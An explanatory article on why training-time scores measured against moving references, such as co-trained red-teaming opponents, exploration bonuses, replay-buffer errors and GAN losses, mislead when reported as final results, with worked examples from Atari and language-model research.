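# Training scores measured against a moving reference and reported as final results in machine learning safety research

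## Training scores, final scores and moving references

A training-time score is a number that researchers compute while a machine learning model is still in training, from the data that training produces. These scores take almost no extra work to compute, and developers watch them to see whether a run is going well. A paper that reports one as the measure of the finished model can mislead readers, especially when the score compares the model with something that also changes during the run, such as an opponent that learns at the same time. Safety researchers often train one model to attack another, train the other to resist, and count the successful attacks as they go.

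### Basic terms

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, a large set of numbers. A training run makes many small updates to those numbers, and a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during the run. In reinforcement learning, the model acts and receives a reward, which is a number for how well it did. The next update makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The model's rule for choosing actions is its policy.

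Some tasks, such as video games, come with their own score. Others need a judge, a classifier or language model that decides whether an output counts as a success. Judges are common in red teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave. Researchers usually report red-teaming results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that a judge marks as successful. Some calculate the share of all attempts that succeed, and others the share of test goals for which at least one attempt succeeds. An attacker that makes ten attempts at each of 100 goals and succeeds once at every goal has an ASR of 10% by attempts and 100% by goals.

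A model can do well on material it trained on without doing well on anything else. Researchers therefore hold out some test material, using it neither to train the model nor to choose a checkpoint.

A score's reference is whatever the model is compared with: an opponent, a judge, a test set, a store of the model's past outputs, or a discriminator (a second network that learns to tell real data from generated data). A moving reference changes during the training run, while a frozen reference stays at one recorded version for every model in the comparison. Re-evaluation after training means scoring the saved checkpoints again against frozen references.

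Reinforcement learning researchers have long separated scores taken during a training run from scores taken after it. In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) call these "evaluation during training" and "evaluation after learning". For simulated robot tasks, they computed the training scores by averaging rewards over recent episodes, while the policy was still changing and exploring. For the scores after learning, they took the last checkpoint of each run and ran it 30 times for 1,000 steps without further learning. The two kinds of evaluation can rank algorithms differently. SAC and TD3, two standard algorithms for these tasks, had the best median performance during training but did relatively poorly on every measure of reliability after it. Chan and colleagues ask researchers to state which kind of evaluation they used.

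In those experiments, the task stayed the same and only the model changed. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends applying the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders to every model, because otherwise a difference in scores may reflect a difference in grading. The guide mainly covers capability tests and excludes red teaming, but the same reasoning applies to any score that depends on a judge.

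### Splitting a change in score into two parts

Write M_t for the score at step t of a run. It depends on the model at that step and on the reference at that step:

M_t = f(model_t, ref_t)

Here f stands for the whole measuring procedure, including the prompts and the number of attempts. Against a frozen reference, only the model can change the score, apart from sampling noise. Against a moving reference, the change between the start of the run (step 0) and its end (step T) has two parts:

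M_T − M_0 = [f(model_T, ref_T) − f(model_0, ref_T)] + [f(model_0, ref_T) − f(model_0, ref_0)]

The left-hand bracket compares the last model with the first, both scored against the last reference, so it measures the change in the model. The right-hand bracket compares the first model's scores against the last and first references, so it measures the change in the reference. The equation holds for any numbers because the middle term, f(model_0, ref_T), is subtracted once and added once. A training log does not contain that term, because the first model is never scored against the last reference during the run. Computing it requires saved copies of both.

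An invented example shows how much can go missing. A team trains an attacker and a defender against each other in the same run, an arrangement called co-training. The score is the ASR by attempts. Afterwards the team plays the first and last versions of each side against each other:

| | First defender | Last defender |
|---|---|---|
| **First attacker** | 20% | 2% |
| **Last attacker** | 80% | 20% |

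This is a small cross-play matrix, a table of results for every saved version of one player against every saved version of the other. The training log holds only the diagonal from top left to bottom right, which starts and ends at 20% and is flat in between if the two sides improved in step. But both sides improved greatly, since the last attacker beats the first defender 80% of the time and the first attacker beats the last defender only 2% of the time.

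The same flat curve would also appear if neither side had learned anything, with 20% in all four cells. It would appear too if both had got worse, with, say, 5% for the last attacker against the first defender and 60% for the first attacker against the last defender. A reader can't tell from the curve alone whether both sides improved, stayed the same or got worse.

Put into the equation, the numbers in the table give a model part of 20 − 2 = +18 points and a reference part of 2 − 20 = −18 points, which cancel. But the equation has a twin, which measures the model's change against the first reference instead of the last:

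M_T − M_0 = [f(model_T, ref_0) − f(model_0, ref_0)] + [f(model_T, ref_T) − f(model_T, ref_0)]

The model part is now 80 − 20 = +60 points, and the reference part is 20 − 80 = −60 points. The attacker gained either 18 or 60 points, depending on which defender the team holds fixed, and both figures are correct.

Part of the disagreement comes from the percentage scale. The attacker's success rate rose tenfold against the last defender, from 2% to 20%, and fourfold against the first, so the gain against the last defender is larger as a ratio but smaller in percentage points. The two gains are closer in odds (successes divided by failures), which rose by a factor of about 12 against the last defender and 16 against the first. Changing the scale can bring the two gains closer, but in general it cannot make them equal, because an attacker may really have improved more against one defender than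 against another.

Economists and statisticians know this difficulty as the index number problem. It arises in the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, a standard method for dividing a gap between two groups into a part that comes from the groups' characteristics and a part that comes from how those characteristics translate into outcomes. The analyst has to choose one group as the reference, and *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) shows that this choice can reverse the conclusion. Among intensive care patients with a moderately raised heart rate, the in-hospital death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. With women as the reference, differences in the patients' condition at admission accounted for +2.1 points of that gap, a statistically significant amount that suggests men arrived in worse condition. With men as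 the reference, those differences accounted for −0.7 points, which was not distinguishable from zero.

Across 139 subsets of the same data, at least one of the two parts changed sign in 27 subsets under linear regression and in 76 under TabPFN, a more flexible, pretrained neural network. Only 2 of the reversals under linear regression and 19 of those under TabPFN were significant at the 5% level.

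Trained models can produce a reversal just as patients can. Suppose the last attacker has specialised so heavily in recent defenders that it beats the first defender only 10% of the time, with the other three cells of the table unchanged. The attacker would then have improved by 18 percentage points against the last defender but got worse by 10 against the first.

Quintero and colleagues advise analysts always to report both answers rather than average them, because the average can hide changes that go in opposite directions. With two factors, this average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint result. It is +39 points in the original table and +4 in the altered one. The second figure would suggest that the attacker had barely changed, when it had gained a good deal against one opponent and lost ground against another. Reporting both answers is easier in machine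 learning than in hospital studies, where nobody can treat one hospital's patients in another after the fact, so the analyst has to estimate the missing term with a regression. A machine learning team that has kept its checkpoints can run the missing match.

Researchers who want to measure only how much the attacker has learned need just one column of the table, provided they name the defender. For example, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) scores attackers against a frozen defender to separate their learning from changes in the co-trained defender.

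### What an average over a run estimates

Authors sometimes report a single score for a whole run, such as the share of all attacks generated in training that succeeded. This pooled score is an average over outputs from many checkpoints. Under certain conditions, a result from learning theory gives it a precise meaning.

*Beating the Hold-Out* (Blum, Kalai and Langford, 1999) introduced a procedure called progressive validation. It sets aside m examples and trains a model on the rest. It tests the model on the first set-aside example, then adds that example to the training data and trains a new model to test on the next, continuing until all m examples have been tested. Each of the m models is tested on one example it was not trained on, and the share of wrong answers is the estimate, ê.

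What ê estimates is the average true error of the m models, ē. That is also the error of a predictor which picks one of the m models at random each time it has to answer, and this random mixture is the predictor that the procedure returns. Blum and colleagues proved that ê is as trustworthy as an ordinary held-out test on m fresh examples, in the sense that the same bound applies to both. For any margin a,

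P(ê > ē + a) ≤ exp(−2ma²)

and likewise for errors in the other direction. With 1,000 examples, the chance that the estimate is more than five percentage points too high is below 1%. They also showed that the expected squared error of ê is no larger than that of a test of the random mixture on m new examples.

The proof depends on testing each model on an example before any model learns from it. The models are not independent of one another, since each learned from the examples that tested its predecessors. But each test example is independent of everything that went into the model it tests. Given the past, the gap between a model's measured and true error therefore averages zero, and such gaps cancel over a long run much as independent ones do. Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile (2001), in *On the Generalization Ability of On-Line Learning Algorithms*, likewise used a learner's performance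 during a run to bound the error of models obtained from it, and their bounds hold for any algorithm that learns from examples one at a time.

Even where the theorem fully applies, it concerns a checkpoint drawn at random, not the last one. If an attacker's success against a frozen defender climbs steadily from 20% to 80%, the pooled score is 50%, which is right for a random checkpoint but 30 points too low for the final attacker. The gap can be wider when learning is sudden. Blum and colleagues tested their method on a problem where the model must find the one informative feature among many. The model's accuracy stays near 50% until few candidate features are left, then rises quickly to 100%. Averaging across such a jump can give a score that almost no checkpoint in the run had.

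The theorem has three conditions:

- The examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
- The correct answer to each example is fixed.
- The model meets each example as a test before it trains on it.

Which of these conditions fails depends on what changes during training. An opponent that learns changes the distribution of situations the model faces. A retrained judge changes which answers count as correct. If the reference also reacts to what the model did earlier, as a co-trained defender does, the draws also stop being independent of the past. Testing before training can still hold in all these cases, because a training loop normally scores an attack before updating the attacker on the result. It fails when the run goes through the same prompts many times, which can happen even with a frozen reference.

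*New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2012) works out how much of the guarantee remains when the distribution changes from D_1 at the first step to D_T at the last. One part is unchanged. With T steps and a loss between 0 and 1, the average of the models' expected losses, each on the distribution of its own step, exceeds the average loss in the log by at most √(2 log(1/δ)/T), with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 steps and 95% confidence, that is about 2.4 percentage points. The pooled score therefore still estimates how a checkpoint drawn at random does against the reference at its own step.

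Judging all the checkpoints against a single later distribution, D_{T+1}, adds another term to the bound, which is the average discrepancy between D_{T+1} and the earlier distributions. The discrepancy between two distributions is the largest difference in expected loss between them for any model in the class. More data shrinks the square-root term but not this one. In the invented example, the last attacker's success rate differs by 60 points between the first defender and the last, so the discrepancy between those two is at least 60 points, and a margin of error that large guarantees almost nothing about a success rate.

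Co-training is an even harder case. Mohri and Muñoz Medina assume independent draws from a sequence of distributions, as when the mix of spam changes from month to month regardless of what the filter does. Training a defender on the attacker's successes violates that assumption.

### Wrong numbers, wrong labels and misreadings

Criticism of published scores tends to run together three different faults.

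A number is wrong when it doesn't estimate the quantity researchers meant to measure. This can result from a bug in the scoring code or a biased procedure, such as reporting the highest of many noisy checkpoint scores as that checkpoint's true performance. Correcting the calculation fixes the error.

A correctly calculated number can also be mislabeled. For example, a table might present the share of successful attacks over a whole co-training run as the final attacker's success rate. The authors then have to either change the label or test the final attacker.

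*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) found that papers on Atari games, a standard testing ground for reinforcement learning, had reported several different quantities as an agent's performance. Some gave the average score of the final policy after learning had stopped, and some gave the score of the best policy found during training. Others gave the area under the learning curve or the average score over the last episodes of training. Researchers then compared results across papers without accounting for these differences. In the game Centipede, one algorithm reached a high score early and then lost it, while another, DQN, peaked much lower but was more stable. The unstable algorithm looks much better when judged by its best policy or by the area under the curve, and neither measure shows its collapse.

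Machado and colleagues recommended a training-time score as the standard. They proposed averaging the scores from the last episodes of training and reporting that average at several points in the run. This rewards agents for performing well while they learn, which an agent that should keep improving with experience ought to do. The recommendation is sound for Atari because the games do not change in response to the player, but it would not carry over to an agent whose opponent was also learning.

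Ordinary benchmark scores have a similar labelling problem, because evaluators often report one percentage without saying which of two kinds of accuracy they mean. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes a language model's accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The two percentages may be nearly the same, but their uncertainties differ, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark's own questions without differing significantly on the wider population. NIST's remedy is to define the measure explicitly.

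Readers may also quote a training-time score as a final result even when the paper labels it correctly. *CoER* (2026), a paper on defending language models against instructions hidden in the material they process, shows attack success rising during co-training. It presents the curves as training diagnostics, warns that changing tasks and opponents rule out causal conclusions, and evaluates the finished defence on fixed checkpoints. A reader who cited the rising curve as proof that the defence had weakened would be misreading a correctly labelled score.

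A critic who calls a paper's result misreported is claiming that the number is wrongly labelled, and has to support that claim with evidence. The critic must show from the method section, code or logs how the authors computed the number, and then show that the text or table presents it as something else. A re-evaluation that gives a different figure is not enough, since 20% and 80% are both correct success rates for the last attacker in the invented example. If the paper does not state which checkpoints and which reference were used, the critic can fairly say that the label is incomplete, but not yet that it is false.

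## Exploration bonuses and replay buffers in reinforcement learning

One of the simplest moving references is a record of what the agent has already seen. Researchers compare new situations with this record and reward the agent for novelty, because in some games the ordinary reward almost never arrives. The standard example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), to earn the first points the player must climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and on to a platform, climb down a second ladder, dodge an enemy, climb a third ladder and pick up a key. DQN explores with a rule called ε-greedy, taking a random action a small fraction ε of the time and otherwise the action it rates highest. It scored 0 after 200 million frames (screen images) of play.

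An exploration bonus gives such an agent something to learn from before the first points arrive. At each step the agent receives

reward = game points + β × novelty

where β is a constant that the researchers choose. The rules for game points stay the same throughout the run, but the novelty term depends on everything the agent has done so far.

### How the bonuses work

The basic bonus is β/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s, including the current visit. It uses a square root because the uncertainty of a statistical estimate typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations.

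Plain counting breaks down when the same screen rarely appears twice. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a pseudo-count. They used a density model, which assigns a probability to each screen on the basis of the screens so far. Let ρ be the probability of a screen before the model learns from its latest appearance, and ρ′ the probability afterwards. If the model worked like a table of counts, with this screen making up N̂ of n̂ observations, the two probabilities would be

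ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1)

Solving for the pseudo-count N̂ gives

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose ρ is 0.01 and one more appearance of the screen raises it to 0.010989. The formula gives 0.01 × 0.989011/0.000989 = 10, the correct count for a screen that made up 10 of the first 1,000. A screen whose probability rises more, relative to its starting value, has a lower pseudo-count and earns a larger bonus. Because the density model generalises, a screen the agent has never seen can still have a positive pseudo-count if it resembles earlier ones.

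Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, dispensed with counts. Their method has three steps:

1. The researchers create a target network with random parameters and freeze it. It turns each screen into a list of numbers that have no particular meaning.
2. A second network, the predictor, trains on the screens the agent visits and learns to output the same numbers as the target.
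3. The bonus for a screen is the squared distance between the two outputs.

Neural networks usually make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so the distance is large for new screens and small for familiar ones. Burda and colleagues checked this by training a predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with images of one other digit. The predictor's error on new images of the other digit fell as that digit's share of the training data grew.

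### Why the bonus misleads as a score

Under the count formula, the bonus for a state is β on the first visit, β/10 on the hundredth and β/100 on the ten-thousandth. Suppose β is 1 and an agent with a fixed policy passes through the same 50 states once in every game. Its total bonus is 50 in the first game, 5 in the hundredth and 0.5 in the ten-thousandth. In the equation for splitting a change in score, the model part is zero and the reference part is −45 points from the first game to the hundredth.

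Averaging the bonus over many games would not fix this. The agent's average bonus over the first hundred games is 9.3, nearly twice what the same policy earns in the hundredth game. The bonus can also rise while play gets worse. If the agent forgets its route after 10,000 games and enters ten states it has never seen, its bonus jumps from 0.5 to at least 10.

How fast the bonus fades depends on settings that have little to do with the agent's skill. Bellemare and colleagues used 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), where the added 0.01 prevents division by zero. The bonus is 0.5 for a screen with a pseudo-count of 0 and 0.005 for one with a pseudo-count of 100. Their pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the real number of visits, and that fraction depended on the density model. Burda and colleagues found that running more copies of the game in parallel would have changed how fast their bonus faded, so they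 limited the data for the predictor to keep the rate constant. They also divided the bonus by a running estimate of its spread, so its unit changes during the run.

Researchers disagree about how closely the fading of the exploration bonus reflects the agent's familiarity with its environment. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) says the signal disappears as the predictor adapts, calls this a serious drawback of random network distillation, and attributes it to generalisation. A predictor that generalised well enough would match the target even in rooms the agent had never entered. Burda and colleagues had considered that objection and took their test on digits as evidence that ordinary training does not produce that much generalisation. On either view, a falling bonus is poor evidence of how well the agent plays.

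Some bonuses have the opposite fault and never fade. Burda and colleagues also tested an agent whose bonus was its error in predicting features of the next screen. It ended up moving back and forth between two rooms because the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so the agent could not predict which side of the doorway it would be on. Its prediction error stayed high even though it was discovering nothing new. Its final average was 400 points, compared with 8,152 for random network distillation.

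The fading bonus affects behaviour as well as measurement. When Burda and colleagues trained agents on the bonus alone, four of five runs in the best setting peaked at 6,700 game points. Their scores then fell because picking up the same objects again no longer earned any bonus.

### Prediction error on a replay buffer

A second number in many training logs has a moving reference too. DQN learns a value q(s, a), its estimate of the total future reward after taking action a in state s, with rewards counting for less the later they come. It keeps its past moves in a store called a replay buffer, draws samples from the store, and computes for each one

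error = r + γ · max q̃(s′, a′) − q(s, a)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, γ is the discount per step, and the maximum is over the possible next actions a′. The values q̃ come from the target network, an older copy of the agent's network that the algorithm refreshes at intervals. This network is unrelated to the random target of the previous method. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) refreshed the copy every 32,000 frames when they re-tested exploration methods in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*. Training reduces the size of the error, so the logged figure compares the agent with its earlier estimates on its earlier experience.

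That error can reach zero while the agent learns nothing useful. If an agent without an exploration bonus never finds the key in Montezuma's Revenge, every reward in its replay buffer is zero. A network that predicts zero everywhere then has zero error, even though the agent has scored no points.

Refreshing the target network can also make the error misleadingly small. In a game that gives one point per step forever, with γ = 0.99, the true value is 100. If the network and its copy both start at 0, the first target is 1, and the error falls from 1 to 0 as the network learns it. When the algorithm refreshes the copy, the target becomes 1.99 and the error rises to 0.99 before falling again. After 100 refreshes, the estimate is about 63, which is 37 below the true value, but the error in the next round starts at only about 0.37. A small error shows that the network's estimate is close to a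 target computed from its recent copy, and both may be far from the true value.

The buffer's contents also change. While an agent repeats one route, its buffer fills with familiar moves that are easy to predict. When it reaches a new room, it adds moves that its network predicts badly, so the error may rise just as play improves. Some agents, including the one that Ali Taïga and colleagues used, draw surprising moves from the buffer more often, which also changes the average error.

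Keeping one buffer and one target network fixed would make the errors of different checkpoints comparable. Those errors would still only measure agreement with old estimates, and an agent's play depends on which action it gives the highest value, not on how accurate the values are. Researchers have to run a checkpoint in the environment to measure how well it plays.

### What the papers on Montezuma's Revenge reported

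The main papers on exploration bonuses report game points as their result, rather than the bonus. The game is a fixed reference for these points. But, like other Atari papers, they differ in which score they report.

Bellemare and colleagues reported training scores of 2,461 points after 50 million frames and 3,439 after 100 million, averaged over five runs. One of the runs consistently reached 6,600. When Burda and colleagues cited this work two years later, they listed its score as 3,700 points in their table and gave its best return as 6,600 in their text.

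The number of rooms can be misread in a similar way. Bellemare and colleagues wrote that their agent had learned a policy which "consistently navigates through 15 rooms", compared with two rooms for an agent without the bonus. Their supporting map marks every room the agent visited at least once during training. This total cannot fall, even if the agent forgets how to reach most of the rooms, so it shows how much the agent explored rather than what the final policy could do.

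Burda and colleagues labelled their 8,152 points as final training performance. They also reported a longer experiment with fewer parallel games, which averaged 7,570. One of its runs completed the first level once, for a best return of 17,500. A much larger experiment averaged 10,070, with one run averaging 14,415. These averages are unstable because a run's score can depend on a few discrete choices, such as whether the agent goes left or right from the first room. When the researchers repeated one experiment with ten random seeds instead of five, they found a large discrepancy, though changes to their code may have contributed.

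A best score also rises with the number of attempts. An unchanging policy that completes the level once in 10,000 games on average has a 1% chance of completing it at least once in 100 games and a 63% chance in 10,000. Since training involves a very large number of games, the best result is a poor predictor of what the agent will do in the next game.

Go-Explore, an algorithm from a team at Uber, achieved much higher scores, and the team also tested the finished networks. In its first phase, the algorithm keeps an archive of places in the game and the route to each, returns to one by loading a saved game, and acts at random from there, without training a network. In the second phase, a network learns to imitate the best routes. *Go-Explore* (2019) reports scores for both phases of two versions, one that used only a shrunken image of the screen and another that added knowledge of the game,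 such as the player's position and the number of keys held.

| Method | Average score in training | Best single figure | Average of frozen policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-counts (Bellemare and colleagues), 100 million frames | 3,439 | 6,600 (one run) | not reported |
| Random network distillation (Burda and colleagues), 1.6 billion frames | 7,570 | 17,500 (one game) | none in the main text |
| Go-Explore, screen image only | 57,439 (first phase) | – | 43,763 |
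| Go-Explore with game knowledge | 148,220 (first phase) | 18,003,200 | 666,474 |

The Go-Explore rows show that a training score can be too high or too low. When Go-Explore used no game knowledge, the finished networks scored about a quarter less than the routes from the first phase, but when it did, they scored four and a half times as much. Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018), in *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, had explained how the networks could outscore the routes. Levels beyond the third are nearly identical, so a network that learned to complete the first three could keep going well past the end of the routes it had imitated.

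### The dispute over random action repeats

The standard Atari simulator is deterministic, so an agent can get a high score by memorising a sequence of button presses. To prevent this, Machado and colleagues recommended "sticky actions", in which the game has a 25% chance at each frame of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. If a memorised sequence contains 20 changes of action, the chance that all 20 take effect on time is about 0.3%.

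In their original announcement, Lehman and colleagues varied only the start of the game, making the agent wait a random number of frames, up to 30. They did not use sticky actions. Their networks averaged 35,410 points, or 469,209 with game knowledge. The group compared these figures with a previous best average of 11,347. Burda and colleagues, however, had used sticky actions.

Go-Explore's developers argued that exploring and coping with randomness are separate problems. Simulators can nearly always be made deterministic and can reload a saved state, so they argued that researchers may as well use these features to find a solution first and make it robust afterwards. Reloading let them solve the first level 45 times faster than replaying each route from the start. The objection is that agents trained with randomly repeated actions throughout are solving a harder problem, so a higher score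 for Go-Explore does not show that it explores better under the same conditions.

The later paper tested saved networks with sticky actions and obtained the averages in the table, 43,763 and 666,474. Both are higher than in the announcement, but the team had also retrained the networks, so the increase does not measure the effect of sticky actions. The results do show that the finished networks had not only memorised button presses. They do not settle whether reloading saved games was a fair advantage, which depends on the benchmark's purpose. A successor, *First return, then explore* (2020), reported an average of 1,731,645 for its finished policies with game knowledge, above the human world record of 1.2 million.

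Some evidence suggests that sticky actions preserve rankings between ordinary learning agents. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a software framework for such experiments, found that sticky actions usually lowered scores but that Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, still beat DQN. Other details of the protocol can matter more. Bellemare and colleagues trained a different agent with their bonus under sticky actions, and it scored 142.5 points when training episodes ended with each lost life but 1,127 when they ended only with the game.

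### A re-test under one protocol

Ali Taïga and colleagues gave several exploration methods the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, the same 200 million frames and the same sticky actions. The comparison included two density models for pseudo-counts, known as CTS and PixelCNN, and the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM), which pays for errors in predicting the results of the agent's own actions. It also included noisy networks, which explore by adding noise to the network's parameters and pay no bonus. These were the average scores over five runs on Montezuma's Revenge and on Gravitar, another game with rare rewards:

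| Method | Montezuma's Revenge | Gravitar |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 780 | 1,999 |
| Random network distillation | 5,199 | 1,246 |
| Pseudo-counts (CTS) | 5,028 | 1,442 |
| Pseudo-counts (PixelCNN) | 4,652 | 1,338 |
| ICM | 2,796 | 1,333 |
| Noisy networks | 2,435 | 1,338 |

On Montezuma's Revenge the bonuses clearly help, but the newer random network distillation has almost no lead over the older pseudo-counts. After 100 million frames, CTS pseudo-counts scored 5,119 with Rainbow, compared with 3,439 in the original paper. Much of the apparent progress since 2016 may therefore have come from better learning algorithms. On Gravitar every bonus did worse than ε-greedy, and across all 60 games the bonuses gave no significant overall improvement. Training for a billion frames did not help much, and on Montezuma's Revenge only random network distillation gained from the extra frames. The researchers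 noted that a bonus may collapse late in a run and leave the agent with little reason to explore.

The re-test also has weaknesses. The researchers tuned each bonus on its final score in Montezuma's Revenge, so that game was not held out and its results may overstate the bonuses' benefit. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) acknowledged in an earlier version of the work, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, that they had left out techniques the original paper had shown to be critical to random network distillation. Rainbow may also make a bonus partly redundant, because it replays rare and surprising moves more often.

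Ali Taïga and colleagues plotted training curves, so their study does not show how much the scores of frozen policies would have differed from those recorded in training. They corrected a comparison between different learning algorithms and amounts of training. Testing frozen policies alone would not have exposed that problem, because the best agent's score might still have been due to its algorithm rather than the bonus.

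### The case for scoring agents while they learn

The training scores that Machado and colleagues recommend for Atari show how quickly an agent improved, which a test of its final policy cannot. In the re-test, for example, CTS pseudo-counts averaged 232 points on Montezuma's Revenge after 10 million frames, while random network distillation averaged 1.5. By 100 million frames, their scores were almost the same. The final scores alone would not show that CTS pseudo-counts started to find rewards much sooner, which is a large part of what an exploration method is supposed to do.

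Their protocol also measures training in frames, because agents that survive longer get more data from a fixed number of games. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) followed the recommendation and reported scores during training, averaged over 100 consecutive games. The recommendation does not apply to an exploration bonus or a replay error, because the meaning of each changes during a run.

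Chan and colleagues measure reliability both during and after training, because different uses of an agent call for different measures. During training, they measure how much a score fluctuates over time, how much it varies between runs, and how bad the worst drops are. One measure is the drawdown, the difference between the current score and the highest so far. These measures matter when an agent keeps learning while in use, where a sudden lapse may do harm, and when developers must test many checkpoints to find the best one. After training, they measure the spread of the fixed policy's scores and the average of its worst results, which someone who plans to deploy that policy needs to know.

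These measures are misleading if they are computed from an unsuitable score. For the invented agent with the fixed route, the drawdown in game points is zero, but the drawdown in bonus reaches 45 after a hundred games. An analyst who used the bonus would conclude that a stable policy had nearly collapsed.

### Bonuses for language models

Researchers have recently adapted exploration bonuses to language models trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists studies that reward uncertain answers, answers whose meaning differs from earlier ones, and answers that random network distillation marks as unfamiliar.

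Older exploration bonuses do not transfer easily to language models. *Count Counts* (2025) cites the varying length of responses and the vast number of possible actions. It considers pseudo-counts from density models too slow and computationally demanding, so it trains a network to estimate visit counts directly. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) avoids extra networks by measuring novelty from the language model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

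*CDE* (2025) scores a model partly against itself. The reward includes a bonus based on perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns its own answer a lower probability. This bonus cannot exceed a fraction 1/κ of the ordinary reward. If κ is 4 and a correct answer earns 1 point, the total reward is at most 1.25, and it can fall to 1 as the model grows more confident in the same correct answers. The logged reward would then drop by 20% with no change in accuracy. The cap limits this distortion and also keeps the model from pursuing novelty at the expense of quality.

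For tasks such as mathematics problems, a better final measure is easy to define because the correct answers do not change during training. Developers can leave out the bonus and score a saved checkpoint on held-out problems. They also need to state the number of attempts per problem, since some studies train directly for pass@K, the chance that at least one of K answers is correct. A model may improve on that measure by giving more varied answers, without becoming more accurate on a single attempt.

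## Loss curves and sample quality in generative adversarial networks

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator gets its training signal from a second network that learns at the same time and has the opposite aim. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) introduced the method as a way to produce new data, such as images, that resemble real examples. A GAN's training loss depends on both networks, so by itself it is a poor measure of image quality.

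### The two networks and their objective

The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image x and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image is real. Both networks train on the same quantity:

V(D, G) = E_data[log D(x)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E is an average over real images in the first term and over generated images in the second, and the logarithms are natural. The discriminator's updates raise V and the generator's updates lower it. V reaches its maximum of 0 when the discriminator outputs 1 for every real image and 0 for every generated one.

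Training alternates between k updates of the discriminator and one update of the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues used k = 1, because training the discriminator to its optimum before every generator update would take too much computation. The logged value therefore measures the current generator against a discriminator that has only partly adapted to it.

### What the best discriminator would measure

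Suppose the generator is frozen and the discriminator can be any function at all. Let p_data(x) be the probability of image x among real images and p_g(x) its probability among generated ones. The image contributes this much to V:

p_data log D + p_g log(1 − D)

Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives p_data/D = p_g/(1 − D), so the best output is

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

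For example, D* is 3/4 for an image that is three times as common among real images as among generated ones. Putting D* back into the objective gives

V(D*, G) = E_data[log(p_data/(p_data + p_g))] + E_g[log(p_g/(p_data + p_g))]

Now let m be the average of the two distributions, so that p_data + p_g = 2m. Each logarithm then contributes −log 2, which makes −log 4 in total. The rest is KL(p_data‖m) + KL(p_g‖m), where KL(p‖q), the average of log(p/q) under p, measures how far p is from q. Half of that sum is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), so

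V(D*, G) = −log 4 + 2·JSD(p_data, p_g)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between the real and generated distributions is 0 when they are identical and log 2 ≈ 0.693 when they do not overlap. With the best discriminator, the GAN objective V therefore ranges from −1.386 for a perfect generator to 0 for one whose images never coincide with real ones.

### Why the same loss can mean opposite things

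A discriminator that outputs 1/2 for every image gives V = log ½ + log ½ = −log 4 ≈ −1.386, regardless of what the generator produces. This value can therefore occur because the generator is perfect or because the discriminator has learned nothing.

An invented example shows how far off the logged value can be. Half the real images are cats and half are dogs. One generator draws perfect cats but never draws dogs. This failure to produce some kinds of image is called mode collapse. The best discriminator against this generator outputs 1/3 for cats and 1 for dogs, but the table uses 0.99 for dogs to keep the logarithms finite.

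| Generator | Discriminator | V |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs, perfect | 1/2 everywhere | −1.386 |
| Cats only | 1/2 everywhere | −1.386 |
| Cats only | trained against cats only | −0.960 |
| Dogs only | trained against cats only | −5.160 |

V rises by 0.43 between the second and third rows, although the generator has not changed. In the last row, the generator has switched from cats to dogs, and the out-of-date discriminator classifies nearly every fake as real. The generator's loss looks far better than a perfect generator's, even though the generator still leaves out half the data.

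Since no discriminator can beat the best one, (V + log 4)/2 is never larger than the true JSD. A high V therefore means that the two sets of images can be told apart. At V = −1.386 this lower bound is zero, so the sets may or may not be distinguishable. Many programs log the discriminator's loss as −V, which makes the ambiguous value +1.386.

Even a high V is a poor guide to how the images look. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, plotted V/2 + log 2, the estimate of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, for GANs trained on small photographs of bedrooms. With a standard convolutional generator, the images improved while the estimate rose or stayed flat, often close to its maximum of about 0.69. The discriminator could separate real from generated images almost perfectly throughout, so its loss could not reflect the improvement.

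### The Wasserstein critic

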